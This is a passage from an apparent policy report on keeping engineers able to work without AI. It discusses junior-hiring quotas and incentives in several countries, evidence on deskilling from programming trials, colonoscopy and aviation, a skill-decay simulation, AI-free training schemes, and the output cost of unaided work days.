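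A preceptorship of this kind would only partly teach juniors to work without AI, because they would use it throughout, directing agents to produce code and then analysing the result. They would get better at checking AI output, but a person can learn to spot a bad fix without learning to write a good one. The coaching assistant helps by making juniors try first, but they can still turn to it for help, which they would lose in an outage or if the model were no longer trusted. Russinovich has said that some university classes should treat the use of AI as cheating, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer Pipeline*. A company that wanted a reserve of engineers who can work without AI would have to add periods of unassisted practice and a test without AI at the end.

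Nobody has published results from a software preceptorship. InfoQ reports that Microsoft is piloting such programmes, and Hanselman wants the company to measure senior engineers partly by their effect on other people. If preceptors' pay and promotion still depend on what they ship, they will drop the teaching first. Some developers also worry that seniors will refuse to train people who might replace them.

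There is a little evidence on chat-log review. Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, gave ten engineers with at most a year's experience a 30-minute debugging task and an AI agent. Five senior engineers then reviewed the juniors' code, prompts and reflections without knowing whose they were. On unfamiliar work, juniors tended to rely too much on the agent or to correct its errors with little intuition. Feng and colleagues suggest that juniors write down and justify their main prompts, and that seniors review these along with the code. This is a sensible way to find out what a junior has misunderstood, but the study didn't measure whether anyone learned from the reviews.

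The example reserve has about 150 trainees at any time, so it would need 30 to 50 preceptors. If the preceptors were also members of the reserve, up to a quarter of its 200 qualified people would be teaching. Teaching would probably help them keep some of their own skill, since they would have to understand a failed run to explain it.

### Ways to make companies hire juniors

A company can adopt preceptorships because its managers believe in them. Charity Majors, the technology chief of the software company Honeycomb, wrote in response to the proposal that senior engineers led the push at the companies she has seen start hiring juniors in recent years. A government that doesn't want to depend on such enthusiasm has several policy tools.

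| Instrument | What a company has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Binding quota | Give juniors a set share of posts | It can hire them and teach them nothing |
| Quota with an opt-out fee | Meet the quota or pay for each missing junior | Companies with high training costs will pay |
| Hiring credit | Hire juniors and claim money for each | The state pays for people whom companies would have hired anyway |
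| Procurement preference | Show that it trains juniors when bidding for public contracts | It has no hold on companies that don't want the contracts |
| Disclosure rule | Publish figures on junior hiring and training | Nobody has to act on the figures |
| Voluntary pledge | Keep its own promise | It can quietly drop the promise |

A hiring credit can waste a lot of money on posts that a company would have filled anyway. Suppose a company would hire 40 juniors without the credit and hires 50 when the state offers $50,000 for each. The state pays $2.5 million for ten additional posts, or $250,000 per additional post. Paying only for hires above the first 40 would cost $500,000. But a company growing as fast as Anthropic would soon pass any fixed baseline without changing its behaviour, so a credit for ML would need a baseline that grows with total technical hiring.

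Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, proposes that companies report AI-related job cuts above a threshold, AI-linked changes in headcount, and spending on training. Public buyers would favour vendors that maintain their capacity to train apprentices. Rohde models the reporting on existing rules for disclosing developments that matter to investors, and would extend it to big cuts in training and growing dependence on outside AI platforms. The paper presents an argument and no new data. Rohde concedes that companies can game the thresholds and that firms subject to the procurement rules may shape them in their own favour.

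A threshold for job cuts would do little here, since the decline has come from reduced hiring. A better disclosure rule for ML would require a company to report how many people with under two years' technical experience it hired into ML posts in the past year, and how many such people it employs. Companies couldn't easily dispute these numbers, and a public buyer could use them to score bids. Combining disclosure with bid scoring is cheap and probably the best place to start, though a company with no interest in government work could publish embarrassing figures every year without changing its hiring.

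### What quotas did in Colombia, Belgium and France

Colombia has the most instructive apprentice quota. A 2002 reform required companies with at least 15 employees to take on about one apprentice for every 20 workers. The number rose in steps, from one apprentice at 15 employees to two at 30 and three at 50. Instead, a company could pay a fee of roughly one monthly minimum wage for each month an apprentice's place stayed empty. Apprentices were cheap to employ because companies could pay them less than the minimum wage for part of their training.

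*Unwilling to Train?* (Caicedo, Espinosa and Seibold, 2022) used the steps in the apprentice requirement to identify which companies wanted apprentices. A company with 29 employees that hired one more had to take a second apprentice or pay. In sectors with high skill requirements, companies tended to avoid apprentices, and unusually many stayed just below a step. Companies in low-skill sectors tended to seek apprentices, and some grew just past a step so that they could have more.

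Caicedo and colleagues then estimated that training imposed large costs on many of the companies, especially in high-skill sectors. They still concluded that expanding apprenticeships would bring substantial benefits overall, because employers gain from a larger supply of trained workers. In their simulations, rules that varied by sector produced similar benefits and distorted company size less.

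A simple calculation shows why high-skill companies resist. The net cost of a trainee for a year is

c = w + m − v,

where w is the trainee's pay and overheads, m is the cost of the teacher's time and v is the value of the trainee's work. In a job that takes weeks to learn, v soon catches up with w. In ML the teacher is expensive and the trainee may produce little for a year. AI makes both problems worse, because it raises the value of what the senior could have been doing and performs many of the tasks that once made a beginner useful.

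Suppose a junior ML engineer costs $250,000 a year and does work worth $150,000. A preceptor who costs $600,000 a year spends 40% of their time on four juniors, which adds $60,000 for each. The net cost is $160,000 per junior. A company that cares only about this year's accounts will pay any opt-out fee below that amount.

French companies with 250 or more employees must have trainees on work-study contracts for at least 5% of their workforce, or pay a supplement to the apprenticeship tax. The supplement is 0.4% of the wage bill if trainees make up less than 1% of the workforce, or 0.6% if such a company has at least 2,000 employees. It falls in stages to 0.05% for companies with 3% to 5% trainees. At the 0.4% rate, a company with no trainees pays about 8% of one average salary for each trainee it is short (0.4 / 5 = 0.08). If an ML company's staff earned $300,000 on average, it would pay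 $24,000 per missing trainee, far below the net cost of $160,000.

The staged rates also weaken the incentive as a company approaches the target. A company with 1,000 employees that goes from 30 trainees to 50 saves half an average salary in total, or 2.5% of a salary for each extra trainee. Companies above 3% can avoid the supplement without reaching 5% if their number of trainees has grown enough in a year. The law counts trainees across the whole workforce, so a bank can meet its quota with trainees in branches and call centres even if its ML team has none. But the quota also includes doctoral students whom companies employ under France's Cifre scheme, a detail worth copying for ML.

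From 2020 the French state paid employers up to €8,000 for each new apprentice. New apprenticeship contracts rose from about 300,000 in 2018 to more than 800,000 in 2022, with much of the growth in higher education. The subsidy was only part of the cause, because a 2018 reform had also loosened the rules. Many of the additional apprentices were students who already had good prospects. That is a poor result for a youth employment programme, but it might suit a reserve of engineers who can work without AI, since ML companies would want such students.

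Belgium set a much higher penalty for refusing. Under its Rosetta Plan, which took effect in 2000, private companies with 50 or more employees had to employ young people equal to 3% of their workforce. Companies that fell short had to pay about €75 a day, or around €27,000 a year, for each missing person. At the time, that was close to the cost of employing a young worker with few qualifications, so a company that would have hired such workers saved little by paying the penalty instead, though the penalty would still be cheap for an ML company.

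Belgian companies could avoid the requirement in other ways. The government could exempt companies in difficulty and whole sectors that had made enough effort of their own. Later rules counted nearly every employee under 26, whatever the contract, so a company that already employed enough young people could comply without creating a post or training anyone. The plan was meant to get school-leavers into work, and a count of young employees is a reasonable measure of that but a bad measure of training.

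A 2025 labour law has since raised Colombia's fee to one and a half monthly minimum wages for each missing apprentice, and a March 2026 decree set out how internships and apprenticeship contracts fit together, as L&E Global's *Colombia* (2026) describes. Even the higher fee is unrelated to what training costs in a high-skill company. A fee for ML would have to be perhaps six or seven times the French one, and a government that charged it would need to be confident that the training was worthwhile.

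### Current pledges and bills

Companies' promises have mostly been about how many juniors they will hire. In February 2026 IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including software developers, but did not say how many posts that meant. It had also rewritten the jobs so that junior developers would spend less time on routine coding and more with customers. This may benefit IBM and the juniors, but it removes some of the practice that a reserve needs. In September 2025 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, set a goal of 1,111 interns for 2026, but an internship of a few months is too short to teach someone to diagnose training runs.

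US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained, and how many posts they had left unfilled, because of AI. The number of unfilled posts is the useful figure for junior hiring, but it depends on companies reporting their own motives, and they could blame the economy instead.

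Neither these pledges nor the bill singles out ML. One programme that does train newcomers to AI research shows that the demand now is for people with good judgement from another field. In autumn 2026 Anthropic invited applications for paid residencies of six weeks to six months, with a mentor, computing time and study time. Applicants need no background in ML, but they should be professors, technical founders or staff-level engineers. The pay is equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year.

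### How a junior quota would fail in ML

A carelessly written quota would count those residents as juniors, since a physics professor may have no ML experience. Companies could also lower the grade of experienced hires or call a mid-level post a traineeship. Employers already stretch the term "entry-level". In a job-board survey reported by Salivio (2026) in *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills*, 77% of European IT workers said that employers ask for too much experience for entry-level posts. A sign of relabelling is a rise in the number of juniors along with a rise in their average experience and pay. An auditor should therefore count years since a person's first technical job and ignore the job title.

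Real beginners may still learn very little if they spend their days supervising agents. By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's staff directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Employees spent about 22% of their time managing agents, more than double the share a year earlier. A junior in such a company could handle a lot of work without ever tracing a fault by hand. One sign of this problem is that juniors spend few hours coding and debugging by hand. A clearer sign is that their scores on unaided tests barely improve in their first year. In that case, the company has met the quota without training its juniors, and hiring more won't fix that until it changes the work they do unaided.

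Poaching is harder to prevent, because a junior who has learned something is worth more to other employers too. Advertised pay for senior developers rose 26% between early 2022 and early 2026, from $137,000 to $173,000, so a company that skips training can offer a juniors' raise large enough to attract them and still save money. This free-riding by competitors is also a reason companies train too little. The sign of poaching is a cluster of departures soon after the preceptorship ends, mostly to companies that hire few juniors. A regulator should check where people went before counting the departures as a failure of a national reserve, since they may still be part of it, but the company that paid for their training may not take on another group.

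## How much practice keeps unaided skill alive

A company that keeps its junior posts open still has to decide how many hours a week its juniors should work without AI, and how many its senior engineers need to stay in practice. Experiments in programming, schools, medicine and aviation are fairly informative about what kind of practice helps, but much less so about how much is needed.

### Learners need to meet the errors themselves

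*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), the trial closest to ML work, tested how programmers learn a new library. It gave 52 programmers 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used it before. A random half had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

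People with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and people without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to debug. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. The debugging result still matters for a reserve, because that skill is one of those most worth keeping.

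Some people used AI and learned a good deal anyway. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Took its code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
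| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the more curious or capable ones may have chosen the better ways. A cautious reading is that a junior can ask a chatbot to explain an idea without losing much, but shouldn't ask it to find the fault.

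More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and the gap appeared at every level of experience. Senior engineers become learners again whenever their company adopts a new training framework, which happens often in ML. A reserve should therefore give them some time without AI when a new tool arrives, as well as regular practice with old ones.

The trial used a chatbot. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because people using them don't have to think out their questions. The quiz came straight after the task, and Anthropic acknowledges that the study doesn't establish whether an immediate quiz predicts long-term skill.

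In a school trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), about 1,000 high-school pupils practised mathematics over several sessions, some of them with a tutor based on GPT-4. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that pupils whose tutor would give answers did 48% better during practice than pupils without a tutor, but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. Pupils using a second version, which gave hints but withheld answers, did no worse on the exam than pupils without a tutor, according to *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026). This is a modest success, since the tutor did not improve their exam results either.

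AI can also coach people while they do the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. Conversation is a very different skill from distributed training, but this result and the one for the hint-giving tutor both suggest that learning depends on whether the person or the AI does the difficult part.

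None of these trials varied the number of unaided hours, so a company can't use them to set a weekly practice schedule. They do support a rule about what learners should do themselves.

### Experienced doctors may lose a habit before they lose a skill

The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

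The AI ran on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

In the second period, these doctors still did 648 of 1,382 examinations (47%) without AI. If AI caused the decline, doing almost half of the examinations unaided was not enough practice to prevent it.

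There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused all of it. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free capacity to see other patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that busier or more tired doctors might have found less. (Total workload may have risen by less than the figures suggest, because the screening had stopped.)

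Detection was also only 25.3% when the AI was on, lower than before the centres had any AI. Trials usually find that this kind of AI raises detection, so something else, such as a different mix of patients, may have lowered the rate both with and without AI. The fall in unaided detection remained after statistical adjustment for patients' age and sex, but that adjustment can't account for unrecorded differences. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study lacks withdrawal times, the time doctors spent inspecting the bowel on the way out. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

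Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors shift attention to other parts of the job when a tool reliably does one part. They want hospitals to schedule practice with the AI off and to audit results separately with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needs rigorous trials.

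*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is a less well-validated measure than adenoma detection. The rate for experienced doctors was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after it was removed. For inexperienced doctors it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

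Neither change was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that no skill was lost. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether, so any effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI.

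If so, a company should test its engineers on their first day without AI, because in an outage they would have to take over without time to warm up. A test after two weeks of warm-up would show how much skill they can recover, which is useful for a team that may have to work without AI for months.

Other colonoscopy studies are more reassuring, though none is strong. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one hospital for three years and found no decline in their performance without AI, and doctors who were already good at detection improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial on that study, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better, but they studied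 only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

This evidence is probably too optimistic for ML. A doctor using the AI still steers the camera and watches the screen, so even a day with AI includes a lot of practice. An engineer who gives a failing run to an agent and comes back for the answer may do none of the diagnosis.

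### Pilots and the studies of skill decay

Airline pilots have worked with heavy automation for decades. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognizing a failed instrument. Pilots who stayed mentally involved while the automation flew did better at these tasks.

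Hand skills can fade too. In their reply about colonoscopy, Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. But the split Casner and colleagues found makes sense for ML too. Typing a training loop is something like handling the controls, and an engineer who is slow at it can look things up. Working out which of six causes explains a strange loss curve is more like navigating without a map.

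The standard meta-analysis of skill decay (Arthur et al., 1998) supports the same conclusion. It pooled studies of people who had learned a task and then stopped practising. They lost almost nothing in the first day, but after more than a year their performance had dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations. An average person would then do worse than roughly 92% of people had done at the end of training. Performance fell more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that required accuracy than on those that required speed.

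Debugging is a cognitive task that depends on accuracy, so it is among the skills that fade faster. The figure of 1.4 is probably too pessimistic for a senior engineer, because many of these studies used people who had only just learned the task, and an engineer who works with AI every day still reads some code and thinks about models. It is more realistic for a junior engineer who completes an AI-free training period and then spends a year supervising agents.

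### The "enrichment paradox" simulation

Designers may see one AI-free day in five recommended with a number attached. The number comes from a simulation by Park and colleagues, not from measurements of people practising.

The model follows two quantities that run from 0 to 1. *H* is human skill, and *D* is the share of work that people delegate to AI. At each step, skill changes by

α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

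The first part is learning, and α sets its speed. People learn only from the share of work they do themselves, which is 1 − D. They learn slowly when they have little skill to build on or little left to learn, and the small number ε (0.01) allows someone with no skill to start learning again. The second part is forgetting, and β sets its speed. People forget faster when they delegate a larger share of their work.

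Delegation changes by

γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

Here *K* is the AI's capability and D̄ is the average delegation in the group. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, at a rate set by γ, and when their colleagues delegate, at a rate set by δ. Delegating lowers their skill, so the AI's advantage grows and they delegate even more. Park and colleagues call this an enrichment paradox because a better AI can leave people much less capable.

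They simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with an AI capability of 0.9. People started with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about a tenth of their work. The AI was unavailable in 5% of steps. Park and colleagues then required people to do a fixed share of tasks without AI:

| Required practice without AI | Skill at the end |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% of tasks | 0.218 |
| 20% (one day in five) | 0.305 |
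| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% (two days in five) | 0.528 |

Only the 40% level exceeds 0.5, which Park and colleagues use as their threshold for resilience. A straight line between the last two rows would cross that threshold at about 37%. Under a rule of one unaided day in five, skill falls from about 0.8 to 0.305, a loss of more than 60%. That is still 92% more skill than with no rule (0.305 / 0.159 = 1.92), which is the result they emphasise.

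One day in five without AI helps as much as it does partly because Park and colleagues also assume that AI's scope is 70% of tasks. If people do the other 30% themselves, a 20% rule brings their total unaided work to 44% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2). With the paper's baseline rates of α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, someone with a skill of 0.3 gains about 0.011 from each step of practice and loses 0.009 from each step of delegation. Over 100 steps, they gain about 0.48 from the 44 steps of practice and lose about 0.50 from the other 56, so their skill settles near 0.3.

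If the AI can do everything and people work unaided only on the one required day, their skill keeps falling towards zero. At the same skill level, they gain about 0.22 from 20 steps of practice and lose 0.72 from the other 80. An ML company whose agents can take on nearly any coding task is closer to this case. Park and colleagues also list the capability of a leading model from April 2025 as 0.96, above the 0.9 in the simulation. In their model, skill falls steeply as capability rises.

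These objections suggest the model is too optimistic, but it could as easily be too pessimistic. Park and colleagues estimated forgetting from one reported decline in each field. For colonoscopy, they converted the 21% relative fall in Poland into a rate of about 0.02 a week (−ln(1 − 0.21) / 12), which assumes AI caused the whole fall. Some value of β will fit any single decline, so fitting one doesn't test the equation. For pilots, they treated 38% failing a task as a 38% loss of skill, and the 2014 paper they cited for this is about what pilots think about during automated flight.

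Park and colleagues also fitted the learning equation to 20 years of school mathematics scores in 15 countries, with internet use as a stand-in for delegation. The fit is close, but much else changed in those schools over that period. They say that current evidence doesn't confirm the sudden collapse of skill the model predicts, and that it should count as a hypothesis until long-term studies test it.

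The model is useful for comparing assumptions, and it implies that the same weekly practice protects less skill as AI takes over the rest of the week. It isn't enough to decide whether a company should choose one or two days of practice a week. If AI makes work four times faster, the second day would double the loss of weekly output, from 15% to 30%.

### Setting a dose for ML work

None of these studies followed ML engineers for months, so any practice target for them is a judgement. The target should probably count faults diagnosed as well as hours, because an AI-free day spent on routine code gives people little practice at diagnosis, the skill that fades.

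Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which medical trainees needed about 325 colonoscopies in men, and 539 in women, to reach adequate detection. There is no reason to expect the same number in ML, but if a junior worked without AI one day a week, for 45 weeks a year, and traced one real fault each time, reaching 325 would take more than seven years. Real faults alone are too rare to train anyone in a reasonable time, so a programme will have to plant some.

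It makes sense for juniors to do most of their coding and all of their debugging without AI at first, and to add AI as their unaided test scores rise. The trials support letting them ask a chatbot about concepts at this stage. They can also get help with obstacles that teach nothing useful. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, people without AI lost time on Python syntax that had nothing to do with the library, so the researchers gave everyone syntax hints in the main trial.

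Experienced engineers need less practice, because they are keeping a skill they already have. Half a day to a day of diagnosis a week is a reasonable first guess. The Norwegian results suggest that experts can go for months with little unaided practice and still perform, while the decay studies suggest that a year is too long for this kind of task. If scores on surprise tests hold steady, the company can cut the hours. If scores fall, it should first check what people are doing in those hours, since the Polish doctors' results fell even though they did almost half of their work unaided.

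The company should also check that people aren't using AI during practice. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the second pilot, despite a stricter warning. The researchers then moved to a platform that allowed screen recording and confirmed that people in the no-AI group were complying. If a quarter of employees used AI on a weekly day set aside for unaided work, the company would get less practice than it planned.

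A large company could measure how much practice its engineers need by randomly assigning them to no protected practice, half a day a week or a full day a week, and testing everyone without AI at the start, after six months and after a year. It would need about 63 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. Three groups would require 189 people, nearly all of the example reserve of 200. Comparing people's final scores with their own starting scores would reduce the number needed, perhaps by half if the two are closely correlated. Several companies could also pool their engineers if they used the same tests.

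## Training periods and rotations without AI

A company can build unassisted practice (working time set aside for tasks without AI) into people's jobs in several ways. Recruits can go without AI until they have handled a set number of cases. Teams can switch it off for one day a week. Engineers can spend some months at a time in a group that doesn't use AI, or commit to their own answer before consulting it. Companies, universities and airlines have tried versions of most of these, but few have measured the results.

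### When to switch the AI off

One measure that Singh and colleagues list, crediting a 2026 paper by Keren and colleagues, is to require a minimum number of cases completed without AI before granting access to it. In ML, a recruit might have to trace 30 planted faults before getting a coding agent. A count is easy to administer, but people learn at different speeds, so passing a supervised test is a better condition. Access can also come in stages: first a chatbot that explains but writes no code, then code suggestions, then agents. These measures don't keep people in practice once they have full access, so they do little for senior engineers.

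The weekly day has its own campaign, a website called No AI Fridays. Its rules for software teams are to turn off AI assistants for the day, write code by hand and read the documentation. Teams may still use AI tools that review handwritten code, so they aren't working entirely without AI. The only adopter named on the site is HTMX, a free web-programming library, and the "CEO" who claims to have ordered the practice at HTMX may be joking.

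Larger employers have tried lighter versions. The consultancy BCG describes an Indian bank that holds an AI-free session on the first Friday of each month, with case studies, design exercises and team reviews. It also describes a US telecommunications company that is introducing an annual three-day hackathon without AI, which takes up little more than 1% of a working year. In BCG's study of 70 senior executives, only one company in ten had a company-wide strategy or targeted measures against deskilling. There seems to be no public example of a leading AI company that schedules AI-free time for its engineers.

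A rotation would suit ML better than a weekly day without AI in one respect, because tracing a fault in a training run can take several days. If each of the 200 people in the example reserve spent three months out of every 24 in a group without AI, the group would have 25 members at any time. They could maintain a small, handwritten training system that a continuation team could start from. The company could give them separate machines with no AI installed, which is simpler than enforcing a ban on everyone's laptop every Friday.

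The drawback is the 21 months between rotations, since the studies of skill decay suggest that diagnostic skill fades sooner. Frequent practice also seems to help pilots. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots in a simulator and found that short-haul pilots, who take off and land more often, made smaller errors when flying by hand than long-haul pilots. Among the long-haul pilots, recent practice seemed to matter more than total flying hours beyond 2,000 or 3,000, according to RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from a regional aviation safety group for the Americas. Members of a reserve would therefore need some weekly practice between rotations.

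Having staff commit to an answer before they use AI takes the least time of these approaches. At Shell, junior staff must frame a problem on their own, test their assumptions and produce a baseline analysis before they use AI to refine it. BCG reports that they ask better questions, give clearer reasons for their decisions and progress faster towards independent work, but it gives no figures and mentions no comparison group.

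Engineers can adopt a similar habit without a company rule. Osmani (2026), in *Don't Outsource the Learning*, recommends writing two or three sentences about the likely problem before asking AI for a fix, and occasionally recreating a piece of AI-written code from scratch. An engineer whose training run diverges could write down the most likely cause and a test that would confirm it before opening the agent. If this took 15 minutes for each of five faults a week, it would use about 3% of a 40-hour week. The notes would also show how often each engineer's first guess was right, which would make a decline easy to notice. But the agent still does the rest of the diagnosis, so the habit is more useful for people who check AI's work than for people who may have to do that work themselves.

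### Building a language model by hand at Stanford

Stanford's course CS336 is probably the best existing template for an ML training period. Students build a language model with very little ready-made code, and write at least ten times as much code themselves as in other AI classes. The spring 2026 course lasted about ten weeks and had five assignments. Students wrote and trained a small model, sped up the code and spread it across several chips, estimated how performance would improve with scale, turned raw web pages into training data, and trained a model to reason about mathematics.

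Students may ask a chatbot low-level programming questions or conceptual questions about language models, but may not use it to solve the assignments. The staff strongly encourage students to turn off AI code completion, which the staff have found "makes it much harder to engage deeply with the content." The policy roughly matches the second grade of restriction, no AI-written code, and is consistent with Shen and Tamkin's results.

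The staff also wrote instructions for the coding agents that students might use, describing the agent's role as "Teaching Assistant, Not Solution Generator" (Stanford, 2026). An agent shouldn't write Python or pseudocode, fill in unfinished sections or point to other people's implementations (AI Beat, 2026). If a student asks how to build a component, the agent should ask what they have tried and refer them to the lectures. A student who wants the answer can open another chatbot, so the policy still depends on honesty.

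Companies could use much of this directly, because the lectures and assignments are public. Nearly all the expense would be the trainee's time. Ten weeks of a junior who costs $250,000 a year comes to about $48,000. Renting one of Nvidia's B200 chips cost about $5 to $7.50 an hour in March 2026, so if a trainee needed 200 hours, that would add $1,000 to $1,500.

Students in the course mostly debug small programs they have just written, but a reserve engineer in an emergency would have to find a fault in a huge system that other people, or AI, wrote. To fill this gap, a company could follow the course with several weeks of practice finding faults planted in its own code.

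### What happened when regulators encouraged manual flying

Airlines have faced the same problem for longer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) analysed flight data and found that pilots' errors in manual flying had increased. Its 2013 safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (SAFO 13002), encouraged, but did not require, airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, for example when workload was low.

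Three years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards...* (2016) found that the FAA had not checked whether pilots were flying by hand any more often. The auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines. Two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, and only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. One airline restricted manual flying to "low-threat" environments, which its managers said their pilots rarely or never flew in.

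Asking pilots how much they practised would not have solved this problem. The auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Their average scores were still below the FAA's standard, which was 4 on a five-point scale, and ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs.

The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (SAFO 17007, 2017) advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and to let the captain judge when conditions allow it. It advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supported them. The FAA repeated that advice in *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is still guidance and not law.

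The FAA is stricter about simulator training. A 2013 rule, which airlines had until 2019 to follow, requires pilots to practise particular manoeuvres by hand, including slow flight, stalls and recovery from a bounced landing. The FAA leaves decisions about manual flying on ordinary flights to airlines and captains.

Pilots have had little practice at manual flying under that discretion. RASG-PA reported in 2024 that pilots at three large airlines flew manually for an average of less than five minutes per flight. There is no comparable figure from before 2013, so the alerts may have helped a little or not at all.

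Some proposals for medicine exaggerate what airlines do. Ophthalmology Times reports a recommendation that hospitals require a minimum amount of unaided practice after they introduce AI, as it says aviation does for routine flights, but the FAA has no such quota. Medicine has no proven alternative. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish colonoscopy study, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now."

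The FAA's objection to quotas applies to ML too, because nobody has shown how many hours of practice an engineer needs. But captains need discretion partly because flying by hand in bad weather or heavy traffic can add risk, while an engineer who debugs a test cluster by hand endangers nobody. In ML, the greater danger is that busy people left to decide for themselves will hardly practise. A company should therefore set a provisional quota, record how much people practise from the first week, and adjust the quota as test results come in.

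### What an unaided day costs

Suppose an engineer produces one unit of work a day without AI and *g* units with it. If a fraction *f* of working time is unaided, average daily output falls from *g* to (1 − *f*)*g* + *f*. As a share of what the engineer would produce with AI all the time, the loss is

f(g − 1) / g = f(1 − 1/g)

The part in brackets is the share of working time that AI saves on a task, which is three-quarters if AI makes someone four times as fast.

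| Unaided time | g = 2 | g = 4 | g = 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three months in every 24 (f = 0.125) | 6.3% | 9.4% | 10.9% |
| One day a week (f = 0.2) | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Two days a week (f = 0.4) | 20% | 30% | 35% |

Working one day a week without AI reduces an engineer's output by at most 20%, however good AI becomes. A company therefore doesn't need a precise value for *g*, the factor by which AI multiplies output. Anthropic's staff estimate theirs at about four. If it is actually three, the weekly day reduces output by 13% instead of 15%. If only a tenth of the engineers belong to the reserve, and the rest are equally productive, the company loses about 1.5% of its output.

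The absolute loss has no such ceiling. Each day without AI loses the equivalent of *g* − 1 days of work done by hand, which is one day at *g* = 2 but seven at *g* = 8. Managers may therefore resist unaided days more each year, even though the percentage loss barely changes.

The formula assumes that labour limits output, so it overstates the loss from an unaided day if researchers spend much of the week waiting for chips or for experiments to finish. It also assumes that *g* is the same for every task and that agents stop when their user does. An engineer who sets agents running on Thursday evening and reads the results on Monday loses less than the table shows. The company can lose more if an unaided engineer holds up colleagues.

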